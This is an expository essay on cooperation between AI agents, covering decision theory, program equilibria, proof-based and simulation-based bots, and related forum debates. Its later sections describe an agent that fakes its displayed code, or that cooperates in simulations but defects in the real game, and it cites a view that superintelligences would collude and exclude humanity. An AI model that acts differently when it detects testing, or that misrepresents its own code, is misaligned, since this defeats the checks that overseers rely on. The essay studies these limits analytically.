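# Is verification or decision theory the bottleneck for cooperation between AI systems?

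## What is the question, and what would count as a bottleneck?

Game theory, the philosophy of rational choice and AI safety all study cooperation between AI systems. These systems are software agents with different goals whose results depend on each other's actions, such as two trading programs, two assistants that negotiate for different customers or, further off, two systems far more capable than any person. Often both parties would gain from an agreement but still fail to reach or keep it. The states and companies that build such systems face the same problem with each other.

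Writers disagree about why AI systems can fail to cooperate. Some blame the way the systems reason about each other. This is a matter of decision theory, the rule by which an agent chooses an action given its beliefs and goals. Others blame a lack of verification. Verification here means evidence, independent of the other party's word, of what that party is running, doing or bound to do.

### The game

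The usual model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two AI agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A one more point whatever B does, so A does not need to guess B's choice. Game theorists call such an option strictly dominant. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

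### Three decision theories and an exact copy

Now suppose that B is an exact copy of A, with the same program and the same inputs. People can't be copied like this, but copies of software are common. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that different people may well send copies of the same agent to act for them.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best causal effects and ignores mere correlation. A's choice does not cause B's, even if B is a copy of A. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*, so A and its copy both defect and get 1 each.

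Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent pick the act that would be the best news. If A cooperates, that is conclusive evidence that its copy does too, and A gets 2. If A defects, its copy also defects, and A gets 1. So A cooperates. Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict between causal and evidential reasoning in 1969, and as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, philosophers have argued ever since about which is right.

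Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the same act for a different reason. The agent chooses as if setting the output of the decision procedure it shares with copies and accurate predictors. Because both players run the same procedure, either both cooperate or neither does. FDT descends from the "timeless decision theory" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output". FDT and EDT differ when two choices are correlated for some reason other than shared reasoning, such as both players having taken a drug that makes people generous. An evidential reasoner may count its own generosity as good news about the other player, but a functional reasoner does not, because the correlation comes from the drug rather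 than a common procedure.

### Knowing, committing, punishing, reasoning

People arguing about cooperation often conflate four things that can occur separately: knowledge of what the other party will do, its inability to back out, a penalty for backing out, and good reasoning about all three.

If A is a causal reasoner and learns for certain that B will cooperate, A defects and collects 3. The certainty removes A's worry about being too trusting, but it doesn't give A a reason to cooperate. A would have a reason if it had evidence that B's move *depends* on A's, for instance that B runs a program that cooperates only with cooperators. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes make their moves depend on each other in this way.

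A system is committed to a course of action when it cannot later depart from it. A secret commitment does little good. If B has programmed itself to cooperate exactly when A does, but A cannot see this, A has no more reason to cooperate than before. Proving what code a system runs now also does not prove what code it will run next week.

Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks an agreement. In the payoffs above, defection earns one extra point, so a guaranteed penalty of more than one point makes cooperation the better act even for a causal reasoner. If a breach is detected with probability *d*, the penalty *F* must satisfy *d* × *F* > 1. For example, a one-in-four chance of detection requires a penalty above 4 points. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for poor verification, as long as somebody is able and willing to impose them.

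Players who meet repeatedly can enforce cooperation themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy, which is to cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. Suppose each round counts *γ* times as much as the one before. Permanent cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − *γ*). Defecting now brings 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). Cooperation is at least as good once *γ* reaches one half. The players don't need an unusual decision theory or copies of themselves, but each must be able to see what the other did in the previous round. The strategy also can't work without future rounds, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that "a nuclear war is fought only once."

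An agent can reason with a flawless decision theory and still have a false belief about whom it is facing. It will then cooperate with a cheat, or defect against a partner that would have cooperated in return. The agent acted correctly on bad evidence, so this is not a failure of decision theory.

### A test

A factor is the bottleneck for a given pair of parties if improving it alone would raise cooperation, while improving the others alone would not. "Good decision theory" means that an agent takes into account any links between its own choice and the other party's. "Good verification" means that each party can establish what rule the other is following and that the other will stick to it. This presupposes that the parties have some way to commit themselves. The table sets out what the two camps expect.

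| | Good verification | Poor verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision theory** | Both views: cooperation | Decision-theory view: cooperation, between agents that reason alike. Verification view: defection, because neither can tell whether the other reasons alike |
| **Poor decision theory** | Decision-theory view: defection, because each still argues from dominance. Verification view: cooperation, because each can adopt a conditional rule that the other can inspect | Both views: defection |

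The dispute is only about the top-right and bottom-left cells. If the parties cooperate at top right and defect at bottom left, decision theory is the bottleneck for parties that start with neither. If the results are reversed, the bottleneck is verification.

Two other results are possible. The parties might cooperate in both of the disputed cells, in which case either improvement is enough and there is no single bottleneck. Or they might defect in both, because cooperation needs both good reasoning and good checking. Then the bottleneck is whichever one the parties lack, which is verification if they reason well but cannot inspect each other, and decision theory if they can inspect each other but reason badly. Two people could therefore agree about how cooperation works and still name different bottlenecks, because they have different parties in mind.

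### Which parties?

The dispute concerns two kinds of party, and the differences between them matter for the test. One kind is AI agents, which have code or weights that another agent could in principle read, run or copy. Two such agents may be near-duplicates, and they may meet only once.

Unlike AI systems, states and companies bargaining over AI have no source code that determines their decisions, and they can't be copied and run to see what they would do. But they deal with each other for decades, and they can respond to a breach with sanctions or by breaking the agreement themselves. They also want to check different things, such as how many chips a rival has or what it is training on them.

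Conitzer and Oesterheld use nuclear disarmament as a model for parties who prepare for a single high-stakes game by taking turns giving up options. Each side wants both sides to have fewer warheads, but neither wants to scrap most of its own before the other has started. So each step has to be verified before the next one begins, and the steps have to come in an order that never gives either side a reason to stop. Such an order doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method does it quickly for every large game. This process requires verification at every step and depends very little on the correlation between the two sides' reasoning.

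The two kinds of party also overlap. When a company sends an AI agent to negotiate, one can treat the agent as the player, or the company as the player and the agent as its move. Much of the theory of programs that read each other's code takes the second view. It requires the designers to be rational and, as Conitzer and Oesterheld say, leaves aside how the agent should learn or reason.

### Where people argued about it

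Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, where the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* in April 2009. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of the player's choice. Later exchanges between Dai and Yudkowsky over timeless decision theory contain most of what people still argue about.

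Dai imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's source code, and each designer receives what their AI earns. Dai argued that both designers should build AIs that defect, whatever theory the AIs use elsewhere, because the designers choose independently and neither AI can show how it was made. Yudkowsky replied that this argument undermines itself, because anyone who concludes from a single argument that both designers will defect is already treating their choices as linked, which is the situation his theory is meant to handle.

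Dai's second argument is stronger. Suppose an agent starts out as a defector and could rewrite itself to follow the better theory. If it cannot prove that it has done so, others must treat it the same whether or not it converts, so converting only loses it points. Yudkowsky replied that the others' choices can depend on whether it converts if they can guess or simulate its code. But he also accepted that a timeless agent defects against an opponent whose choice does not depend on its own. Dai allowed that cooperation might come about if somebody invents a technology for proving source code. Their disagreement was narrower than it looks, because both made cooperation depend on a link between the two agents' choices. They differed over how much evidence of that link agents would have without such a technology.

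Suppose a share *q* of the population reasons as A does, so that their choices match A's, and the rest always defect. If A cannot tell which kind it has met, then with the payoffs used here its expected payoff is 2*q* from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A should therefore cooperate only if *q* is above one half. The theory provides this rule, but applying it requires evidence about *q*.

Dai also suggested how two AIs might supply the missing proof. They would bargain over a joint decision procedure, build a new machine to run it while each watched the construction, and then transfer all their resources to that machine and shut down. Another participant asked for a version simple enough to program in Python, and Dai offered a simpler game in which a trusted service builds machines from the programs that players send in. The game settles the logic of the proposal, but it assumes a service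 that both sides trust, which is the hard part to get.

The quarrel reached a larger audience on 15 August 2023, when Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer famous as a hacker, for about ninety minutes on YouTube. Their writings do not divide neatly into Yudkowsky for decision theory and Hotz for verification.

The next day, Hotz wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) that their point of disagreement was whether superintelligent AIs could "solve" the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and both cooperate. He was "99% sure" that two complex systems could not do this in the real world with limited time. He knew that Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) had built simple agents that cooperate by proving things about each other's source code, but he did not see how practical AI agents could do the same, and he expected AIs to remain inscrutable matrices of numbers.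 Marcellino raised the same doubt on LessWrong, arguing that a superintelligence's "source code" is likely to be a neural network and that proofs about it may be computationally infeasible.

So far this is the verification view. But Hotz also thought the payoff matrix makes the solution very clear, because each player wants to defect while the other cooperates, and both end up defecting. This is the dominance argument, which an evidential or functional reasoner facing a copy of itself would reject. He added that source code is the last thing he would give to someone he was negotiating with. That objection is about willingness to share code, so it would stand even if checking were technically easy.

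Yudkowsky's position also includes a demand for verification. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects a group of superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they can reason about each other's code, or about probability distributions over it. His example of such a bargain is conditional on one agent being able to verify the other's commitment, which he says rules out human-level minds. He thinks superintelligences would have both the right theory and the means to check. In terms of the table above, he and Hotz disagree mainly about which column such systems would be in.

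Forum discussion after the debate produced an answer to Hotz's worry about secrecy. Rather than expose themselves, the parties could each send a small, readable program to negotiate for them in a sealed arena that reveals only the verdict. Another participant asked what would make the parties respect the verdict and was told that this is a separate question. The questions are separate, but a party deciding whether to disarm needs answers to both.

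### The two views at full strength, and their rivals

The case for decision theory is that defecting gains an agent a point only if it can change its own move without the other's changing too. Agents that reason alike can't do this. They will make the same choice, so their real options are 2 points each or 1 point each. An agent that recognizes this may not need to inspect the other before cooperating, while one that doesn't will defect even if it can inspect the other perfectly, because the dominance argument for defecting applies whatever it learns.

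The case for verification starts with the conditions that decision theories place on cooperation. Each theory that favours cooperation in a one-shot game does so only if the other agent is a copy, reasons alike, or will reciprocate. A rival that means to defect has every reason to fake that condition, so until an agent can check, it can't tell whether the theory's advice applies. Once it can check, the choice of theory matters much less. Even a designer who reasons causally will submit a program that cooperates with cooperators if the opponent's program can read it, because submitting it *causes* the opponent to cooperate.

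Both cases assume that the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it could lie elsewhere, for example in the incentives. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 and earns the lower of the two numbers, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, split equally if they tie. The agents want nearly the same thing, but at 7 and 7 each earns 9 and could earn 10 by dropping to 6. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is 0 and 0. If the bonus is below 2, dropping from 7 to 6 no longer pays, and high quality becomes stable without any inspection or new decision theory.

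Enforcement is another possible bottleneck. A state may see its rival break an agreement and have no response it is willing to carry out. Better monitoring would not solve that problem, because the state already knows about the breach.

Bargaining problems also arise, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability *r*. A earns 2*r* on average and B earns 3 − *r*. If *r* is at least one half, neither does worse than under mutual defection. The possible deals therefore range from 1 for A and 2.5 for B to 2 each, and a mirror-image set favours A if the roles are swapped. Two agents that can read each other perfectly, and that both know defection is wasteful, may still hold out for different deals.

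## Does cooperation follow once programs can read each other?

Suppose every AI agent can read every other agent's code, without effort or error, before it acts. If the verification view is right, cooperation should be possible even for designers who reason in the ordinary causal way. Economists and computer scientists have studied this case since the 1980s and have found programs that make cooperation stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, though their proofs rely on conditions that real AI systems may not meet.

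### The program game

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the last section, but each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the two outputs determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium of this game.

Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). His example is two programmers who share a computer. Each has a program that tells the computer whether to open their disk space to the public, and each wants the other's space open and their own closed.

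Being able to read code doesn't force anyone to cooperate. If B submits a program that ignores its input and always defects, A can't earn more than 1 whatever it submits, so two such programs are still in equilibrium. The important question is whether the larger game also has cooperative equilibria, which the original game lacked.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation follows the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz later derived the same rule from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, so one program can compare another's text with its own.

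If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits a different program, even one that differs by a single character, B's program detects the mismatch and defects. A then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so any deviation lowers A's payoff by at least one point.

The dominance argument for defection fails here because it requires B's *move* to stay fixed when A switches. In the program game, only B's program is fixed, and its move depends on what A submits. A can no longer reach the outcome worth 3, in which A defects and B cooperates.

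The programs must match exactly to cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a program will defect against a copy of itself with an added comment, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. A version in C++ and a version in Python defect against each other too. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one extra space would also prevent cooperation, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Two people can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but probably not if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for more complicated jobs.

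One could give the program a list of approved texts, but then somebody has to decide in advance whom to trust. Looser checks on the text are easy to cheat. Oesterheld remembers a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### The folk theorem

Copy-checking can support many outcomes besides an even split. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best reply is then to defect too.

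Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs exactly when some choice of strategies, possibly randomized, yields those payoffs and each player gets at least its threat point. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

In his construction, all players submit the same text. For each player, it specifies an agreed strategy and a punishment that the others carry out if that player deviates. Each program compares the texts it has received and plays its agreed strategy if they all match. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out that player's punishment.

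The agreement could be one of the lopsided deals from the last section, such as 1.5 for A and 2.25 for B. Either player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so this deal is just as stable as the one that gives each player 2, and the theorem gives no way to choose between them.

The grim trigger strategy also keeps a deal in place by threat, but it needs future rounds in which to punish. Here each program reads the other before it moves, so it can punish an offence in the same round. In principle, the threat therefore works even in games played only once, including the nuclear war that Conitzer and Oesterheld had in mind.

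### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could find out by running the other program, but if each program starts by running the other, the simulations never end.

FairBot, a program designed by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, rather than running the opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs if the programs are coded as numbers. Later papers call the same program DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

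FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, any opponent it cooperates with also cooperates, so no program can exploit it. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists.

When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other will cooperate only if it finds a proof too. It seems that both searches must run out and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and after five minutes of discussion around 95% of them predicted defection.

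The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Here □P means "there is a proof of P". If a system can prove "□P implies P", then it can prove P. So it can prove "□P implies P" only for statements that it can already prove outright. This is surprising because "□P implies P" looks like a harmless statement of trust in its own proofs that a system should be able to prove for any P.

Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This follows from their code, so the system proves "□C implies C", where □C means that C has a proof.

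1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then C". Logicians have a standard way of building sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then verify that proof, so it also proves that Ψ is provable. And because it proves Ψ, it proves that *if* Ψ is provable, then C. Putting these together, it proves C. So □Ψ implies □C.
3. We already know that □C implies C. So □Ψ implies C. But that is just what Ψ asserts, so we have now proved Ψ.
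4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true. By step 3, C follows.

The system can carry out each of these steps itself, so both programs can find the proof. The self-referring sentence lets the proof avoid spelling out "I prove that you prove that I prove" without end, and this takes only a few lines. People who predict defection usually imagine that the proof would need the endless version.

The two programs don't need identical source code to cooperate. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □B implies A and □A implies B, where □ means "it is provable that". A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies (A and B). By Löb's theorem, A and B are both true. Two FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, and so do some pairs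 that use different axioms.

This is also an equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so nobody facing it can get 3, and 2 is the best available.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. By the same argument, a program that cooperates unless it proves the other program will defect defects against itself.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described isn't really a program. No procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, so a search with no limit might never end. Critch's 2016 paper fixes this by limiting the search to proofs of up to *k* characters.

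Every step of the argument above now adds characters to the proof, and the total has to fit the budget. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. Suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that if a certain statement about *k* has a proof within the budget, then the statement is true. Then the statement is true for all *k* above some threshold, as long as the budget grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. (This assumes that the work of checking a proof grows in proportion to its length.) The logarithm appears because the argument's text is fixed except where it mentions *k*, and writing down a number takes about as many characters as its logarithm. For large *k*, the proof is much shorter than the budget allows.

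So two FairBots with large enough budgets cooperate, although the theorem doesn't specify how large. Ten characters is too few to prove even that an unconditional defector defects, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is plenty for that. Critch also extended the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, provided that each program's budget grows with the length of its opponent.

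Proof search can also be too slow, because going through every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the known proof first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. This works for two programs designed with each other in mind, but a program facing an unfamiliar opponent would still need a practical way to find a proof. Critch and colleagues list a working implementation with a practical search method as an open problem.

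Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, but in 2026 two projects checked them in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs, and an AI pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of them play. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) produced about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. They confirmed that DupocBot cooperates with itself for large budgets. They also removed the assumption about the resources needed to check a proof by showing that a weaker bound is sufficient and holds for their system.

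They also found a mistake in the work of Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect", and had stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. With a large budget for searching for proofs, it defects against everyone. A proof of the condition would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false, and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. The condition is therefore true if it can be proved, and Löb's theorem then implies that the program can prove it.

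The outcomes of some match-ups are still unknown because they depend on how long a proof has to be to show that another program's search will *fail*, which is an open question in logic. The main result holds, but predicting how two slightly more elaborate programs will act toward each other can still be a research problem.

### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to the idea of running the opponent's program and found a simple way to stop the regress. With a small probability *ε*, his program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

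When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a probability *ε* of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/*ε* programs on average, or ten if *ε* is 0.1. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move.

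A defector can exploit this unconditional cooperation, so *ε* can't be too large. Suppose B submits Oesterheld's program and A submits one that always defects. With probability *ε*, B's program cooperates and A gets 3. Otherwise it copies A's defection and A gets 1. A averages 3*ε* + (1 − *ε*) = 1 + 2*ε*. Cooperating would have given A 2, so A gains nothing by defecting as long as *ε* is at most 1/2.

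Defecting only some of the time doesn't help A either. If A's program cooperates with probability *p*, B's program cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*p*, and A's average payoff is 1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*. When *ε* is below 1/2, that payoff rises with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating.

The table shows what the program in each row earns on average against the program in each column, with *ε* at 0.1 and a large budget for proofs.

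| | Copy-only | Proof-based | Simulation-based | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-only** | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Proof-based** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Simulation-based** | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

The copy-only program gets 2 points from its exact copy and can't get cooperation from either of the other conditional programs. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other even though they work differently. The simulation-based program's method loses it an average of 0.1 points against a defector.

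A program that simulates its opponent can deal with opponents that nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but one can run a network without being able to interpret it.

With three or more players, the simulations may never end. A program that simulates two opponents, each with probability 1 − *ε*, starts 2 − 2*ε* new simulations on average. If *ε* is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the expected number of simulations grows at each level. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, and each program passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so every branch stops.

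With shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can recover almost the whole folk theorem, covering all achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than its threat point. Without shared random numbers, they provably can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes. So larger groups need a source of randomness that no party can tamper with, in addition to being able to read each other's code.

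### What this asks of the designers

All these results concern ordinary Nash equilibria among the people who choose the programs. As the verification view predicts, a causal reasoner has enough reason to submit a conditional program, because the rival program reads it and responds. Cooperation is possible here even though this is the case of good verification and poor decision theory in the first section's test. I think these results are the best theoretical evidence for the verification view.

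Critch himself takes his theorem to be a problem for causal decision theory. If two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither answer affects the other. A causal reasoner would therefore advise the second FairBot to print "defect" and get a payoff of 3. Critch answers that it is logically impossible for the second to defect while the first cooperates, because the first cooperates only if it has a proof that the second will.

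The two readings are compatible because they concern different choices. Critch is talking about a program's choice when it answers, and the equilibria are about its designers' earlier choice of program. FairBot follows a hard-coded rule and never computes an expected payoff, as Filan remarked of the copy-only program.

Suppose a company deploys an AI agent that reads the other side's code and then reasons causally about what to do, instead of following a fixed rule. It concludes that its choice can't affect the other program's choice, so it defects. A FairBot on the other side finds no proof that the agent will cooperate, so it defects too. Both get a payoff of 1, although each could read the other perfectly. The causal agent would have done better to replace its own reasoning with a fixed rule before anyone read it. Transparency can therefore substitute for a better decision theory only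 if the designer, or the agent itself, can bind the agent to a rule in advance.

### What the theorems take for granted

In Tennenholtz's model, players submit their programs to a computer that runs exactly what it receives. Suppose instead that B can display FairBot but run a program that defects. A's FairBot proves that the displayed code cooperates, so it cooperates, and B gets a payoff of 3.

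A should take that risk only if B's displayed code is more likely than not to be genuine, the same threshold as for meeting a like-minded agent in the last section. But any designer who can fake the display without getting caught gains a point by doing so, so A has little reason to trust the display. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game.

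Someone also has to act on the programs' output. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs may lack the authority to carry out the moves they select. In his disk-space example, the computer could open the files itself. But if the output is "stop the training run", a company still has to stop it.

The theorems also assume that nobody can swap a program after it is read and before it acts. Many agreements would last for months, and developers update their models during that time, so the other side would have to read each update before it took effect.

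Finally, the code has to be open to analysis. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, so every program was sure to halt. For proof-based programs, the code must also be simple enough to verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify within its budget that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyze. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between their toy programs and large language models. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, will help close it.

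A can simulate B's agent without understanding its code, but needs a working copy of the agent and the computing power to run it. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. One that could tell might cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game, which would earn it 3 against Oesterheld's program. In the formal models, the program can't tell because it receives the same kind of input either way, but a deployed agent with a clock or an internet connection might be able to.

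Simulation partly answers Hotz's doubt that anyone could prove things about inscrutable matrices of numbers, because it doesn't require such proofs. But nothing here answers his other objection, that he is unwilling to hand over source code. Oesterheld made the same point to Filan, saying that a developer can deploy a system without disclosing anything about how it works, and then none of these equilibria are available.

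In *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), Ondras tries to avoid mutual code-reading by routing all agents through a wrapper that binds them to what they declare. That would suit opaque agents better, but the parties would then have to trust the wrapper and be sure that nobody can act outside it.

States and companies don't have source code, but Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could work for them. Each of two institutions would adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. They would inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement is circular in the same way as the FairBot argument, and it would come true if both policies were real. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a simpler proof that matches this reasoning. The statement doesn't enforce anything, so it works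 only while the people in charge still follow the policy that the inspectors saw.

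## What can still go wrong when everything is visible?

Suppose engineers have met every objection at the end of the last section. Each side reads and understands the code that the other will actually run, and knows that nobody can swap it. Cooperation is now possible but not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and so is every lopsided deal that the folk theorem allows. Better checking can't fix these problems, so this is the strongest case for the view that reasoning is the bottleneck.

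### The dilemma turns into Chicken

One deal from the last section gives one player 2.25 and the other 1.5. Suppose each designer chooses between two programs. An insisting program demands 2.25 for its owner and defects against any program that won't accept 1.5. An accommodating program accepts 1.5 from an insisting program and otherwise splits evenly.

| | B's program insists | B's program accommodates |
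|---|---|---|
| **A's program insists** | 1, 1 | 2.25, 1.5 |
| **A's program accommodates** | 1.5, 2.25 | 2, 2 |

The game is now Chicken rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a program earns more by insisting when the other accommodates and by accommodating when the other insists. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In two of the game's equilibria, one program insists and the other accommodates, and each designer prefers the one in which their own program insists. In a third, each program insists with probability 1/3, so both insist one time in nine, and each designer averages 1.83.

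The problem of choosing among equilibria, called equilibrium selection, also affects whoever sets the rules. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* that when games have several equilibria, it is unclear how to tell which game is better, even when there are only two to compare.

Two agents can make incompatible choices even when both reason well. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two people who send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

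Suppose the first person thinks the second has submitted one of two programs. With probability *p*, it is a program that picks slot 1 against the exact text "always slot 1" and slot 2 against anything else. Otherwise, it is "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 1" then earns the first person 3*p* on average, while any other program faces slot 2 in both cases and earns at most 1. So "always slot 1" is the best choice if *p* is above one third. If the second person has matching suspicions, they submit "always slot 2" for the same reason, and both people get 0.

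Each program could read the other's code, but neither used it. The designers had chosen their programs before they could read anything, and each chose the program that would be best if a certain belief were true, but that belief turned out to be false.

### Programs that don't fit together

Programs can also fail to cooperate even when there is no dispute over how to split the gains. Oesterheld's note pairing DupocBot with the simulation-based program also covers PrudentBot, designed by Barasz and colleagues, and a program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. But any two of these four programs cooperate, with one exception that depends on how cautious PrudentBot is.

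PrudentBot is meant to exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. The simulation-based program can't fully meet the second condition, because it cooperates with probability *ε* regardless of its opponent. Oesterheld therefore modified PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defect against a defector with some minimum probability.

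Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and PrudentBot's threshold is 0.95. The simulation-based program defects against a defector only 90% of the time, so PrudentBot defects against it. The simulation-based program copies that defection 90% of the time and cooperates without simulating the other 10%. PrudentBot earns 1.2 on average and its opponent earns 0.9, although each program would have earned 2 against a copy of itself. With a threshold of 0.85, both programs would always have cooperated.

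A stranger mismatch involves CupodBot, which is DupocBot with the two moves swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but couldn't prove it. The obvious argument from symmetry had a gap, because swapping the moves in the two programs doesn't swap them inside the system that checks the proofs.

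Duclaux and colleagues fixed the problem by building a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The outcome then follows in a few steps.

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapped, that is a proof that DupocBot defects, which is what CupodBot searches for. Their budgets are equal, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
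2. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail.
3. Without a proof, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CupodBot's owner gets 0.

This holds for every proof budget, but only for proof systems with this symmetry. CupodBot defects even against itself when its budget is large, so this isn't a failure of cooperation between two cooperative programs. It does show that a program can have another's complete source code and still be unable to predict what the other will do. Each program then makes its default move, and the program with the more generous default loses.

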